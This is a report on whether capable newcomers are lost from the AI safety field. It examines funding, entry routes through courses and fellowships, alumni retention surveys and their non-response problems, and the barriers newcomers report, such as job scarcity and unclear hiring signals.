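# The Loss of Capable Newcomers from AI Safety: Evidence, Causes and Costs

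## AI safety as a field, how people enter it, and the argument about loss

AI safety is research, policy and supporting work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including the loss of human control over it. The field is small, and many more people try to enter it than find a place. Some people in the field argue that it loses capable newcomers because the way in is hard to find and the culture puts people off. They consider this loss grave because the field's work may affect humanity's future.

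In this report, a newcomer is someone who is trying to enter AI safety or is in about their first two years of working in it, whatever their age or earlier career. Examples include a student applying for a first research programme and a hospital administrator who wants to run operations for a research group. The term excludes established researchers who resign from an AI company over its policies, because those resignations involve a separate dispute with its own evidence.

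### The work, the employers and the headcount

Technical researchers test AI models for dangerous abilities, study what goes on inside them (interpretability) and look for training methods that make them behave as their developers intend. Some work on security to stop people from stealing or tampering with models. Policy and governance staff do legal and policy research, lobby legislators, write internal rules at AI companies and advise governments. Generalists do operations, management, communications or programme work. Many do field-building, which means recruiting, training, placing and supporting people in AI safety. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Żurek, 2026), an overview of about three years of writing on hiring in the field, treats grantmakers as a further group of 30 to 60 people worldwide who decide where hundreds of millions of dollars go each year.

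The big AI developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have safety teams. Non-profits such as Redwood Research and METR work outside these companies to study and test AI models. Universities have research groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded in 2016. Governments also employ people at bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The field has shifted away from universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* attributes this to companies and non-profits having more money and moving faster, and reports that the average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI.

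Nobody has a good current headcount of people working on AI safety. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, cites a 2025 count of 1,100 people working on existential risks from AI (risks of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's prospects). 80,000 Hours thinks this is probably too low and puts the number at "a few thousand", because the count covers only organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety. A professor who does safety research in an ordinary computer-science department can be left out. Benjamin Todd, one of the organisation's founders, also puts the number of people working on misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their makers did not intend) in the thousands rather than the tens of thousands. The columnist Parmy Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*,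 suggested far fewer, perhaps few enough to fit on one transatlantic flight, but worked from a rough estimate of staffing at the AI companies.

The best estimate is a few thousand people, but it is a loose one. Żurek looked for a reliable figure for 2026 and found none. Staff counts also leave out people who live on a grant or savings while they study and apply. This omission matters to the argument about loss because many newcomers are in that position.

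### Effective altruism and LessWrong

Much of the field's early staff and money came from two overlapping communities. One is effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by using evidence and reasoning. In its early years, its members concentrated on causes such as malaria nets and deworming programmes, and some donated kidneys. Existential risk from AI is now one of their main concerns. Effective altruists account for only a small part of global health work, but Transformer describes them as dominant in AI safety, partly because they took up the problem early. Many founders and staff of Anthropic also have close links to the movement, according to AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026).

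People in the rationalist community want to reason more accurately, and they gather on an online forum called LessWrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays shaped that community, founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago. Many prominent researchers credit his writing on AI and his Harry Potter fan fiction with bringing them into the field. Alignment researchers (those who try to make AI act according to human values) still meet on LessWrong, and some publish their findings there first because replies are quick and detailed. The AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot, admits people who have earned the trust of existing members, and a paid job in alignment is not enough to get in.

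Universities avoided AI safety for a long time. David Krueger, a professor of AI at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed the work as "very fringe". People in the field therefore built their own training programmes, funders and places to publish, concentrated heavily in the San Francisco Bay Area and London, where colleagues are often also friends, housemates or partners. Computer-science students have since become strongly interested in safety, but a newcomer from outside the field's social circles may still have to learn its vocabulary and get to know its people as well as study the subject.

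The same history shows in the funding. Coefficient Giving, which until recently went by the name Open Philanthropy, has strong ties to effective altruism and draws mainly on the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It is also the main funder of Transformer, whose criticism of the field's insularity is therefore partly criticism of its own patron. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which a small grantmaking platform updates regularly, gives these figures for the six funders with the largest expected totals for 2026:

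| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m |

Many of these numbers are best guesses, some money is counted twice because one funder gives through another, and Coefficient's billion covers catastrophic risks in general. Taken at face value, the figures show that Coefficient supplied about 72% of the funding the bulletin lists for 2025 and will supply a little over half in 2026. Even organisations with several funders rely on it. The research non-profit FAR.AI put Coefficient first among its principal supporters in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). The bulletin excludes what AI companies spend on their own safety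 teams.

AI safety may soon have far more money. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports a projection by Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, that AI wealth would add roughly $40bn a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both went public. Anthropic did so in November 2026. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112bn at the offer price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. AI safety will also have to compete for the money with global health, animal welfare and many other causes.

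### The usual way in

A would-be researcher typically goes through six stages, though plenty of people skip one or repeat one.

People entering AI safety first hear of the problem through a podcast, a book, LessWrong, a university group, a friend, or a careers adviser such as 80,000 Hours. They then take an introductory course. The best-known provider is BlueDot Impact, founded in 2022, whose participants read set texts and discuss them in small groups. The course covers what the risks are thought to be and what people are doing about them, and participants need little or no research experience.

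The third stage is a project under a mentor. SPAR, a part-time programme that people can do remotely alongside a degree or a job, matches participants with researchers who have work to share out. AI Safety Camp, an older programme, used to have participants think up their own projects and then look for a mentor. One of the organisers recalled in *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline* that the mentors often weren't very interested. The camp then switched to projects that the mentors proposed.

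The next step is a competitive fellowship, a selective, temporary training or research programme that usually lasts a few months. MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) is the prominent example in technical research, and its applications have risen about twentyfold in three years. In policy, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) runs a well-known fellowship. Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish technical research fellowships in 2026, although many programmes admit fewer than 3% of applicants. Perhaps 15 to 20 governance fellowships add several hundred more people. These are one person's estimates, based partly on then unpublished research. Żurek had been around the field for only four months at the time and relied heavily on material from a few organisations, especially MATS.

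These figures are rough, but if the field employs 3,000 people, it would have to grow by at least two-thirds in a single year to hire every research fellow who finishes in 2026. The number of new jobs needed is somewhat lower, since some people do two or three fellowships and others go back to a degree or a job they already had.

Fellows who do not move straight into work need funding in the meantime. MATS offers some of its fellows an extension to continue their research, and others apply for a grant. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving handed its career-transition funding programme to BlueDot, which now gives up to $200,000, and generally at least $20,000, to people switching to full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. Manifund reports that a decision takes 12 days on average.

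The last stage is getting a job, and the fellowship helps with this too. MATS Research, the organisation behind the MATS programme, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. The interviewees put more weight on having worked with a candidate, or on a trusted colleague's recommendation, than on credentials, interviews or even publications. They felt they could not risk a bad hire because there were too few senior people to supervise juniors. A fellowship lets a mentor watch someone work for months. Some interviewees wanted longer fellowships, because three months was often too short to show who could do research independently and who did well only under close supervision.

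This sequence suits researchers best. Fellowships tend to select for research skill, so generalists looking for a first job have few programmes to apply to. Żurek thinks personal connections are their most promising route. Policy jobs can require residence in Washington or Brussels, a particular citizenship or a law degree. Mid-career entrants, who have roughly ten or more years of experience in another field, can get advice from organisations such as Successif and High Impact Professionals. But they have nothing on the scale of the university groups that bring in students.

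### The argument about loss

Field-builders often speak of a "leaky pipeline". The phrase runs several claims together, and it helps to separate them into five premises:

1. Capable newcomers leave in meaningful numbers. The term for this is attrition: people ceasing to pursue or do AI safety work after a serious start.
2. Navigational difficulty and an unwelcoming culture are important causes. Navigational difficulty is the trouble a newcomer has in learning which roles exist, which steps lead to them, what selectors judge and how they themselves are doing. An unwelcoming culture is a set of norms and conduct that make capable people feel unwanted or out of place for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work.
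3. Those who leave would have contributed more than their replacements. The relevant quantity is counterfactual contribution, the difference between what happens if a person stays and what happens if they leave, counting whoever would replace them.
4. Their loss lowers the field's later capacity: the amount and quality of useful work it can do in a given period, including its ability to train others.
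5. That capacity affects humanity's future, above all by changing the level of existential risk.

The chain is a reconstruction. People who make the argument usually assert one or two of its links and take the rest for granted.

Early versions of the argument about loss came from people who were trying to enter the field or helping others to. In *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline*, JJ Hepburn, who advised newcomers at AI Safety Support, knew of applicants to a major fund who had received no feedback and would not apply again. Hepburn also worried about the person who comes 53rd when there are 50 places, misses a prestigious first step and so looks weaker at every later one. Such a person is a near miss, an applicant judged good enough but turned away for lack of places. Another interviewee had found trying to enter the field demoralising. A third, Toon, who had worked on a defunct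 training project, blamed the "myth that you need to be super smart" and would not risk spending six months and getting nowhere. The interviewer warned that the interviewees were not a random sample.

More recent versions of the argument come from field-builders and rest on how selection works. Żurek sees a "genuine risk of losing many promising people", since even the best assessment methods predict job performance only moderately well and reviewers with thousands of applications have little time for each. This is an argument for premise 1 and partly for premise 3, because if chance decides between similar candidates, some of those turned away would have done better than those admitted. MATS Research makes an argument closer to premise 4. It says that the field needs people who will eventually mentor others and that the shortage of supervisors keeps promising candidates out. 80,000 Hours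 makes the fullest case for premise 5. It holds that advanced AI could cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment and that, because so few people work on the problem, each additional person can make a bigger difference.

The cultural half of premise 2 comes from a different source. Transformer criticises the field for closing itself off from outside collaborators, but its main complaint is that ideas go without proper scrutiny. Concluding that the field also loses people requires a further assumption that capable outsiders notice it is closed and give up.

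Premise 2 also differs from the other four because it bears on the remedy. How serious the loss is depends on the others, which concern how many people leave, what they would have added and how much harm their absence does. If premise 2 were false and the others true, the loss would be just as serious, but clearer guidance and a warmer reception would do little to stop it. The field would then do better to put its effort into creating jobs and finding supervisors.

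## Who counts as lost, and how many people stay

Published figures for the share of people who stay in AI safety run from about a third to over 90%, so they don't settle whether capable newcomers leave in meaningful numbers. The figures cover different groups and are based on different definitions of who had started and who had left. Many alumni also never answered the surveys.

### Telling attrition from similar outcomes

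A departure counts as attrition only if it follows a serious start. A start is serious if the person put real effort into it, by finishing a research project, taking up a fellowship or career grant, studying full-time for some months, or applying repeatedly for jobs and programmes. Reading a book about AI risk or signing up for an introductory course is not enough. The person has stopped if, for a year, they have neither done AI safety work nor looked for any. The one-year threshold is a convention, but a much shorter gap may only be a wait for the next fellowship to open.

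A retention rate is the share of a defined group still doing AI safety work after a stated time. A former fellow who has spent five months applying for jobs lowers this rate, but she does not count towards attrition because she has not given up. Subtracting the retention rate from 100% therefore overstates attrition whenever some people are between jobs and still looking.

Attrition occurs when a person leaves the field, so a rejected applicant counts only if he then leaves, perhaps months later and perhaps because of the rejection. A student who enjoyed the introductory reading and then went into finance does not count because he never entered the field, although recruiters may regret missing him. Someone who postpones a fellowship to finish a degree does not count either, nor does a researcher who moves into AI policy, which is part of the field. A move to biosecurity does count, even if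 the same funder pays for both kinds of work and the person's motives have not changed.

The count also leaves out established researchers who resign, such as those who left OpenAI. A former employee told Fortune (2024) that these departures had reduced the company's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence from about 30 to about 16.

### Five hard cases

A software engineer takes an introductory course, completes a project under a mentor, and applies to four fellowships, coming just below the cut for one of them. She goes back to her old job. If she keeps applying in the evenings, she has not left the field. If she goes a year without applying or doing any safety work, she has left, and her course project and four applications are enough for this to count as attrition. If she had only ever sent one application, she would count as someone who never entered. The fellowship's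 records would show one rejected application in all three cases.

A job title may not show whether a fellow who joins an AI company's product team has left AI safety. When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2024, three said they worked on AI capabilities, meaning making AI systems more powerful. But one described the job as alignment and pretraining at Anthropic (pretraining is the first and largest stage in training a language model), and another was at an incubator, working on start-ups meant to improve AI safety. Only the third, on Anthropic's pretraining team, didn't mention safety. It is better to classify people by what they mostly do than by their employer or label. A fellow who builds features for a chatbot has left AI safety, but one who designs the tests that decide whether the chatbot is safe to release has not, even if both work on the same team. People who think that AI companies create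 the danger may consider the chatbot job worse than leaving for an unrelated field. A retention rate does not show this difference, because it counts the chatbot engineer and a fellow who left to teach mathematics as equally lost.

A lawyer with fifteen years in practice might leave her firm to set up a project on liability for harm done by AI, living first on savings and then on a small grant. She counts as having stayed for as long as she does the work, even though she has no employer in the field and no title that a stranger on LinkedIn would recognise. A rule that required an employer would also exclude founders in their first months, and MATS alumni founded the safety research organisations Apollo Research and Timaeus. But the label "independent" is weak evidence that someone has stayed, because it also fits a person who has run out of offers and reads papers at weekends. Whoever does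 the counting can ask for further evidence, such as a funder, a draft or the number of hours worked per week.

A physicist finishes a fellowship, finds that the work does not suit him and returns to physics. By the definition this is attrition, since he made a serious start and stopped. Whether anything was lost depends on what he would have contributed by staying. Fellowships exist partly so that people can find out whether the work suits them, and if nobody ever left after one, some people would probably be staying who should have left. Such an exit is well judged if the person had good information about the work and their own ability, which people do not always have. One alumnus told MATS that the programme had left them feeling out of place in the community and less involved, then wondered whether this was "maybe a realization for the better". An outsider could not tell whether the alumnus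 had judged well or mistaken a poor reception for a lack of aptitude, and the alumnus did not seem sure either.

In the last case, the answer depends on when people are counted. Someone might finish a fellowship in 2023, spend two years at a bank and then join a safety non-profit. A survey taken during the bank job would count her as lost, one taken a year later would count her as retained, and both would be correct for their date. Under the one-year test she did leave, but the field lost two years of her work rather than the rest of her career. An early count can also overstate retention. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* (2026), by a field-builder who had spent the summer at Constellation, a workplace shared by many safety organisations, points out that a placement figure still includes people who are gone six months later. The same post describes a participant in a residency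 who burned out quickly, moved back towards a conventional career and also cut back on safety work they had been doing before they came. A yes-or-no count has to record this partial withdrawal as either staying or leaving.

### One cohort, several rates

In 2024, 36 MATS fellows took part in a four-month extension of the main programme. About five months after it ended, MATS got answers from 18 of them, and those answers can support quite different conclusions depending on who counts as lost.

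| What counts as staying | People | Share of the 18 |
|---|---|---|
| A job at a technical safety organisation | 1 | 6% |
| Full-time AI safety work of any kind | 11 | 61% |
| At least some safety-related work | 15 | 83% |
| Some safety-related work, or possibly still looking for it | up to 18 | up to 100% |

The bottom row adds three people who were unemployed. MATS says that at least one had aimed for a frontier lab (a company at the leading edge of AI development), but doesn't say whether all three were still applying for safety jobs. The top row is also uncertain, because MATS says elsewhere in the same document that about 17% of the group were at established organisations. Six of the 18 were independent researchers. If all six were among the 11 full-time workers, excluding independent work would cut the full-time rate from 61% to 28%.

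These people also had better prospects than most. MATS had admitted 36 of the 50 fellows who applied for the extension, based on mentors' endorsements, research plans and outside funding. MATS considered the three alumni's unemployment a partial failure of its own efforts to prepare fellows for life after the programme, though it also cited the shortage of jobs.

### What the programmes have counted

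BlueDot Impact carried out the fullest follow-up of people at an early stage. It traced the 342 people who were offered places on a 2022 introductory course on AI alignment, which had received 450 applications. Going by CVs, LinkedIn profiles and application forms, the organisers judged that 18 of the 342 already worked on AI safety. In early 2024 they looked everyone up online, sent out a survey and concluded that 123 were working in the field more or less full-time. BlueDot gives this as 37%, though 123 of 342 is 36%.

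The result is closer to an entry rate. The remaining 64% is not an attrition rate, because many people on an introductory course have made no serious start, and the organisers kept such loose attendance records that they could later only guess who had turned up. Excluding the 18 people who were already in the field, and assuming all 18 were still there, 105 of 324 people (32%) had moved into it within about two years. Of those 105, 85 had said when they applied that they wanted to work on AI safety. BlueDot credits the course with bringing in the 20 who had not, although in its more detailed account it says only that "most" of them would otherwise be elsewhere. Calculating an attrition rate would require the number of people who tried to enter and gave up. They are among the other 219, but BlueDot did not count them separately.

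The organisers were also assessing their own course, and they looked for signs of safety-motivated work in profiles, websites and blog posts. That method can miss people whose work leaves little trace online, and it can overstate the involvement of people who write about AI risk and do little else. But BlueDot started from the full list of people it had admitted instead of relying on survey responses, an advantage few of the other counts have.

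The most informative source on people who reached a selective fellowship is the alumni survey that MATS ran in 2024. MATS sent it to everyone from its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 people (46%) responded. Of these, 49% had a job or internship in alignment or control (keeping AI systems in check even if they are not aligned), and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. People in the field often quote the combined figure of 78%. This figure mixes short and long follow-ups, because some respondents had finished about two years earlier and others less than one.

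More than half the alumni did not answer, and people who have left a field have less reason to fill in its surveys. The 72 respondents were 46% of the alumni, which implies about 157 alumni in total and about 85 non-respondents. Of the respondents, 78%, or 56 people, were still in the field. The true retention rate must therefore lie between 36% (56/157), if every non-respondent had left, and 90% (141/157), if every one had stayed. The same calculation works for a stricter definition and for the extension cohort.

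| Group and definition | Among respondents | If all others had left | If all others had stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 survey, any alignment work | 78% | 36% | 90% |
| 2024 survey, job or internship only | 49% | 22% | 76% |
| Extension cohort, full-time safety work | 61% | 31% | 81% |

The extremes are unlikely. Retention on the broad definition would fall below half only if fewer than 23 of the 85 alumni who did not respond, or about 27%, were still in the field. They would then be about a third as likely to have stayed as those who answered, which is possible but a large gap for people who had all passed the same selection. A reasonable guess for these cohorts is a rate between 50% and 78%, though it depends partly on counting independent research as work in the field.

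Later MATS figures are around 80%, but they describe different groups. When recruiting for its ninth programme, MATS said that 80% of alumni who had graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. In its call for summer 2026 applicants, when it counted 446 fellows, MATS put the figure at about 80% of alumni, with no cut-off date. It later repeated the 80% on its home page, beside a total of over 527 researchers. MATS gave no method or response rate with any of these statements. The cut-off date matters because alumni who finished a month ago have had little time to leave.

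A MATS survey from the third quarter of 2025 shows how rough the data can be. It drew 123 responses, a little over a quarter of the 446 fellows in the call for summer 2026. In its summary, MATS reports that between 50% and more than 80% of respondents, depending on the cohort, worked for AI safety organisations. The table, which covers 106 of the respondents, implies a rate of about 95%. It also places about 81% of the same people at frontier labs, so most of them would have to be in both categories. MATS warns that the people who opted in were mostly engaged and successful alumni, and advises treating the results as an upper bound on the programme's impact. The survey adds very little evidence on retention to the one from 2024.

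For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go*, Christopher Clay used public profiles instead of the programmes' own surveys. He collected 647 profiles of people from nine fellowships, including MATS, GovAI, the research programme ERA and the policy-focused Talos Network, and found that about 80% were working in AI safety. That figure includes current participants as well as alumni, and about one in nine had gone on to a further fellowship. Clay extracted the data with AI tools and then judged by eye who worked in the field. He told a reader who asked that he had not used a formal definition. He described the result as a rough indication, and several readers found it surprisingly high.

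Clay avoided the problem of non-response by using LinkedIn, but people choose what to list there. He estimated that his profiles covered between a third and a half of all alumni. For MATS he had 218, while the programme reported 446. One reader suspected that many of the missing alumni had left the field and removed the fellowship from their profiles because it meant nothing to their new employers, though senior people may also remove it to avoid cold messages. Retention across the nine fellowships would be between 27% and 40% if all the missing alumni had left, and 90% or slightly more if they had all stayed. Around 30 of the people Clay found, or 4.5%, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams, so how he classified them could shift his result by several percentage points.

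Clay was encouraged that his 80% was close to the figure from MATS. The match is weaker support than it looks, because a third of his profiles belong to MATS alumni and both counts probably miss the same sort of people. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety, collected figures in a similar range from other programmes for *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026). The Talos Fellowship reported that 58 of its 83 alumni (70%) were in the field, and LASR Labs, a research fellowship, reported 90%. Talos gave its figure only in an appeal for donations, and LASR only in recruitment posts.

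Despite these faults, the counts make it likely that most people who complete a selective fellowship are still in AI safety about a year later. For the field to be losing most of its fellows, the surveys and profiles would have to be missing very large numbers of people who left. An attrition rate of 20% to 40% easily fits the evidence, and in a field of a few thousand people that could mean hundreds of departures over several years. Nobody has recorded how many of those departures were good decisions.

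### Older estimates from effective altruism

The longer follow-ups come from effective altruism and are now old. In *Why It's Important to Know the Risk of Value Drift* (2018), Joey Savoie reported that roughly half of a group of people he knew in the movement had moved away from their earlier commitments over five years. He mentioned life changes such as starting work, moving city, marrying or having children. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours compared Savoie's result with five other estimates in *More empirical data on value drift* (2020). Todd counted people as having dropped out only if they had stopped both engaging with the community and working on anything it considers high-impact. Of the 16 people in Savoie's sample who had been giving about half their income, or doing something equivalent, seven no longer did so. Only about two of those seven had dropped out by Todd's definition, and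 the rest had cut back to about 10%.

In Todd's other samples, people who had been more involved at the start were less likely to drop out. He and his colleagues judged that about 10 of 69 people who had attended a weekend retreat in 2014 had dropped out six years later, including one of the 24 speakers and none of the 14 staff. A comparison of the movement's 2014 and 2018 surveys, which reached a much wider group, suggested that 40% had dropped out in four years. Todd's five-year estimates, which also counted people who merely became less involved, ranged from about 10% for the most committed and socially integrated to 40% for people who had pledged to donate but were otherwise little involved. He expected most departures to come in the early years and had seen some people return.

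These rates are for effective altruism, not AI safety, and a person can lose interest in effective altruism but keep testing AI models, or the reverse. But if less established people leave more often, figures for fellows will understate attrition among newcomers in general. Fellows have already persisted through the early stages, and they finish with a mentor, a peer group and often another grant.

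### The people nobody follows

These counts leave out nearly everyone who tries to enter AI safety. MATS (2026) had about 2,200 applicants for about 120 places in its summer 2026 cohort, so in one round it turned away roughly four times as many people as it had trained since 2021. If one in twenty of those rejected was capable, had made a serious start and then gave up, about 104 people would be lost, compared with 24 if a fifth of the 120 fellows later left. The one-in-twenty figure is invented, and many rejected applicants will have tried again or found another way in. But even a low rate of loss among them could mean more people lost than the alumni surveys record.

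Thomas-Walters checked 17 training programmes and found none that had published a follow-up of rejected applicants or any other comparison group. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. BlueDot Impact now advertises on its website that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months" of finishing. Thomas-Walters found no definition of an impactful role and no statement of how many people the percentage covers. The figure is also a placement rate, so it doesn't show how many of those graduates stay in their roles.

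The missing follow-up would not be hard to do, because programmes already hold applicants' scores and contact details. Thomas-Walters proposes that they look up everyone near the cut-off, admitted or not, and record who is working full-time on AI safety eighteen months after the decision. Much of that information is public, so the study would not depend on survey responses. Comparing the two groups would show what difference a place had made, and the outcomes of those turned away would give a first estimate of how many near misses enter the field by another route. Most cohorts are too small to study alone, so several programmes would have to pool their data. They would also need applicants' consent or another sound legal basis, because people submitted their details for selection, not research.

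Some of this work may already exist. In a reply to Thomas-Walters, Ryan Kidd of MATS said that Coefficient Giving had investigated the programme's impact in detail several times but never published the results. ML4Good, which runs training camps, responded to the audit by publishing its own assessment, in which it tried to allow for people who had not answered its survey. It also said it would aim to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

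Less is known about people who stop before they apply for a fellowship. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) reports that 67% of participants in BlueDot's June 2024 alignment course attended the eighth session and 50% completed a project, compared with 71% and 36% for the March course. Many of those who dropped out probably never seriously started, and some will have learned enough to decide that the field was not for them. Others may have wanted to continue but not known how. Attendance records don't distinguish these groups, and they omit anyone who studies alone on savings for six months and then gives up.

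## Difficulty finding a way into the field

Navigational difficulty is when newcomers give up because they cannot work out how to get a place in a programme or a job. It is different from a shortage of places, which also makes some newcomers give up. If a thousand good applicants were competing for 30 places, telling them all exactly how to apply would not add any places, though it might change who got in and would save the rest some time. Clearer information brings more people into the field only if places would otherwise stay empty, or if someone could start their own project but does not know that a funder might pay for it.

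According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, many research fellowships and at least a few governance fellowships leave places unfilled while rejecting nearly everyone who applies. This may be because selectors find too few applicants who meet their standard. Jobs for beginners, however, are scarce. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) lists 69 open roles at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026 and classes only 6% of them, about four, as open to people early in their careers.

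Newcomers may be unsure about roles, next steps and the standards selectors use. They may also not know why an application failed or how to pay for trying to enter the field.

### Confusion compared with scarcity

A field-builder in Australia and New Zealand held 35 interviews of about an hour each with local people in technical and governance work, then listed 15 barriers, including both shortages and confusion. A survey then asked people to rate how much each barrier had held them back, from 0 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). Of the 37 respondents, 20 hoped to work in AI safety and 17 already did. The table gives the average ratings for 11 of the barriers. Three respondents worked or hoped to work in movement-building and count only in the first column of figures.

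| Barrier | All (37) | Governance (13) | Technical (21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of local, well-paid jobs | 3.11 | 3.46 | 2.81 |
| Lack of mentorship | 3.03 | 2.62 | 3.30 |
| Not knowing how much they need to learn for the job they want | 2.72 | 3.08 | 2.55 |
| Making and following a career plan | 2.56 | 2.69 | 2.50 |
| Lack of good local training | 2.49 | 2.77 | 2.33 |
| Finding their way around funding | 2.47 | 2.69 | 2.30 |
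| Not knowing where their skills would be most useful | 2.36 | 2.46 | 2.25 |
| Lack of money | 2.24 | 2.92 | 1.90 |
| Not knowing what paid jobs exist | 2.11 | 2.31 | 2.00 |
| Lack of feedback on their work | 2.08 | 1.23 | 2.50 |
| Getting career advice | 1.75 | 1.77 | 1.65 |

The two highest-rated barriers were shortages of jobs and mentors, and even these averaged only about 3, which the survey labelled "moderately". Uncertainty about how much to learn and how to plan a career came next. With so few respondents, a difference of 0.3 could easily be due to chance. Respondents felt both kinds of problem, and probably felt the main shortages somewhat more. The question about jobs was specifically about local ones, which are bound to be few so far from the field's centres in the Bay Area and London.

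Getting career advice was one of the lowest-rated barriers. Most respondents could apparently find an adviser, but many still did not know how much more they had to learn before an employer would seriously consider them, and their advisers may not have known either.

In 2023, a clinical psychologist interviewed 14 people, most of whom had become interested in AI safety between six and 18 months earlier. Almost all found the field hard to navigate, especially those from backgrounds such as psychology or product management. There were many research topics and researchers to follow, and little to show a beginner where to start. One interviewee wanted to work on interpretability but did not know how to do useful research in it, and thought the only people who could help worked at a few organisations such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Only two of the 14 had a financially stable job in the field, although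 many had applied for numerous fellowships and posts.

But several interviewees found the community very helpful and said that people were generally willing to guide newcomers. Many had also benefited from 80,000 Hours' career advice and the introductory course AGI Safety Fundamentals, though both could accept only a fraction of applicants. Most did not mention trouble keeping up with important news about the field. Evidently, newcomers could find plenty of people willing to help and still have no clear idea of what to do.

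The psychologist found most of the interviewees through a Slack group on AI alignment and told them the interviews would be about their problems. Beginners who knew too little to find the group were probably missing from the sample, and people with few problems had less reason to volunteer.

### Which roles exist and what to do next

The most detailed evidence on experienced people comes from 25 interviews in 2026. Eighteen were with professionals trying to enter AI safety, and seven were with organisation leaders or talent practitioners, who recruit people or match them to jobs. The professionals averaged 15 years of experience, in fields such as law, government, consulting and healthcare. Thirteen interviewees called the move into AI safety the most complicated career change they had made.

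These professionals were volunteers, and most came forward because of the interviewers' earlier article on hiring problems in the field. People who had found a job easily had less reason to take part. The interviewers were also generalists trying to enter AI safety at their own expense, and they acknowledged in the earlier article that this made them more likely to see a problem. They did not separate candidates who had found work from those still looking. Their figures count the people who raised a point in conversation, so they are not rates for mid-career entrants in general.

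Four interviewees said that job advertisements used terms with no standard equivalent in other industries, which makes suitable posts hard for specialists to find or interpret. Five described organisations combining whatever work needed doing into one job, so a single advertisement covered several distinct functions. A few pointed out that the field did not yet treat product management or strategic communications as jobs in their own right, although both are established professions elsewhere.

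Many jobs are never advertised. In *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles (FBB #5)*, the blogger gergo (2025) guesses that 30–50% of paid roles go to people who are referred by a contact, start as volunteers or on a small contract, or raise money for their own project. Conor Barnes replied that this matched his impression but that it depended heavily on experience. He put the unadvertised share at over 80% for senior hires and about 20% for junior ones. Neither estimate is based on a count. If Barnes is roughly right, job boards list most of the openings that suit recent graduates but only a minority of those that suit mid-career entrants.

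Would-be researchers at least have a recognised sequence of courses, projects and fellowships. Christopher Clay argued in 2025 that other newcomers have no equivalent because entry programmes are built for researchers. He knew of more than 20 full-time fellowships, but only three were for non-researchers, and none of those accepted more than 2% of applicants. He thought the fellowships turn away people who are very good at research but would be outstanding at advocacy or government work. Newcomers also come to think research is the only way in. Employers then treat a research fellowship as evidence of commitment, which gives former researchers an advantage even when they apply for management jobs.

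Clay based this on about 30 hours of research, including conversations with people in the field. He had also spent six months after a selective pre-university fellowship applying for others without success. An experienced hiring manager disagreed with him about management jobs. This manager would hire a researcher who had moved into management over someone with an MBA and a career in technology companies, because the researcher could be taught to manage people but the other candidate could not be taught enough technical understanding to set priorities. That is a good reason to prefer researchers for running research teams, but it does not explain why someone who will run payroll or organise events should need a research background.

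The imbalance is probably smaller now, given the governance fellowships that Żurek counted in 2026 and newer programmes for generalists such as the Generator Residency. But many governance fellowships also train people to do research, so an operations manager still has fewer programmes to choose from than a policy analyst.

*Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) describes one non-researcher's search for work in the field. Emily Marais, a freelance web designer, decided to move into AI safety in late 2025. Two career advisers told her that the field needed her skills, although she rarely saw them advertised on job boards, and encouraged her to volunteer and take a course. She redesigned one AI safety organisation's events page and another's whole website, took a short BlueDot course and attended an effective altruism conference in London. For six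 months she treated her paid work as a side project. By June 2026 she had promising leads but no paid contract in the field. She had followed the advice closely, and she doubted that many people would get that far.

Someone with the username DW11, who works in communications, read her account differently. DW11 argued that employers who badly needed generalists would presumably not expect months of unpaid work first, so people should stop saying that the field is short of generalists, or at least specify that they mean highly skilled ones. Cathy Bogaart, who has more than 20 years of experience in communications, had also heard that the field needed her skills but had not found the demand. She thought the sector might already be well staffed. On that view, newcomers struggle mostly because jobs are scarce, and they mainly lack an accurate account of their chances.

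### What employers look for

In the 2026 interviews, nine candidates did not know which signals mattered to employers, and three organisations found it hard to judge credentials from outside the field. Five people on the hiring side described screening questions that measured familiarity with the community more than professional competence. Employers asked which events and programmes candidates had attended, or tested their fluency in the community's vocabulary. A newcomer with 15 years' experience in government can do badly on such questions and still be well qualified for the job.

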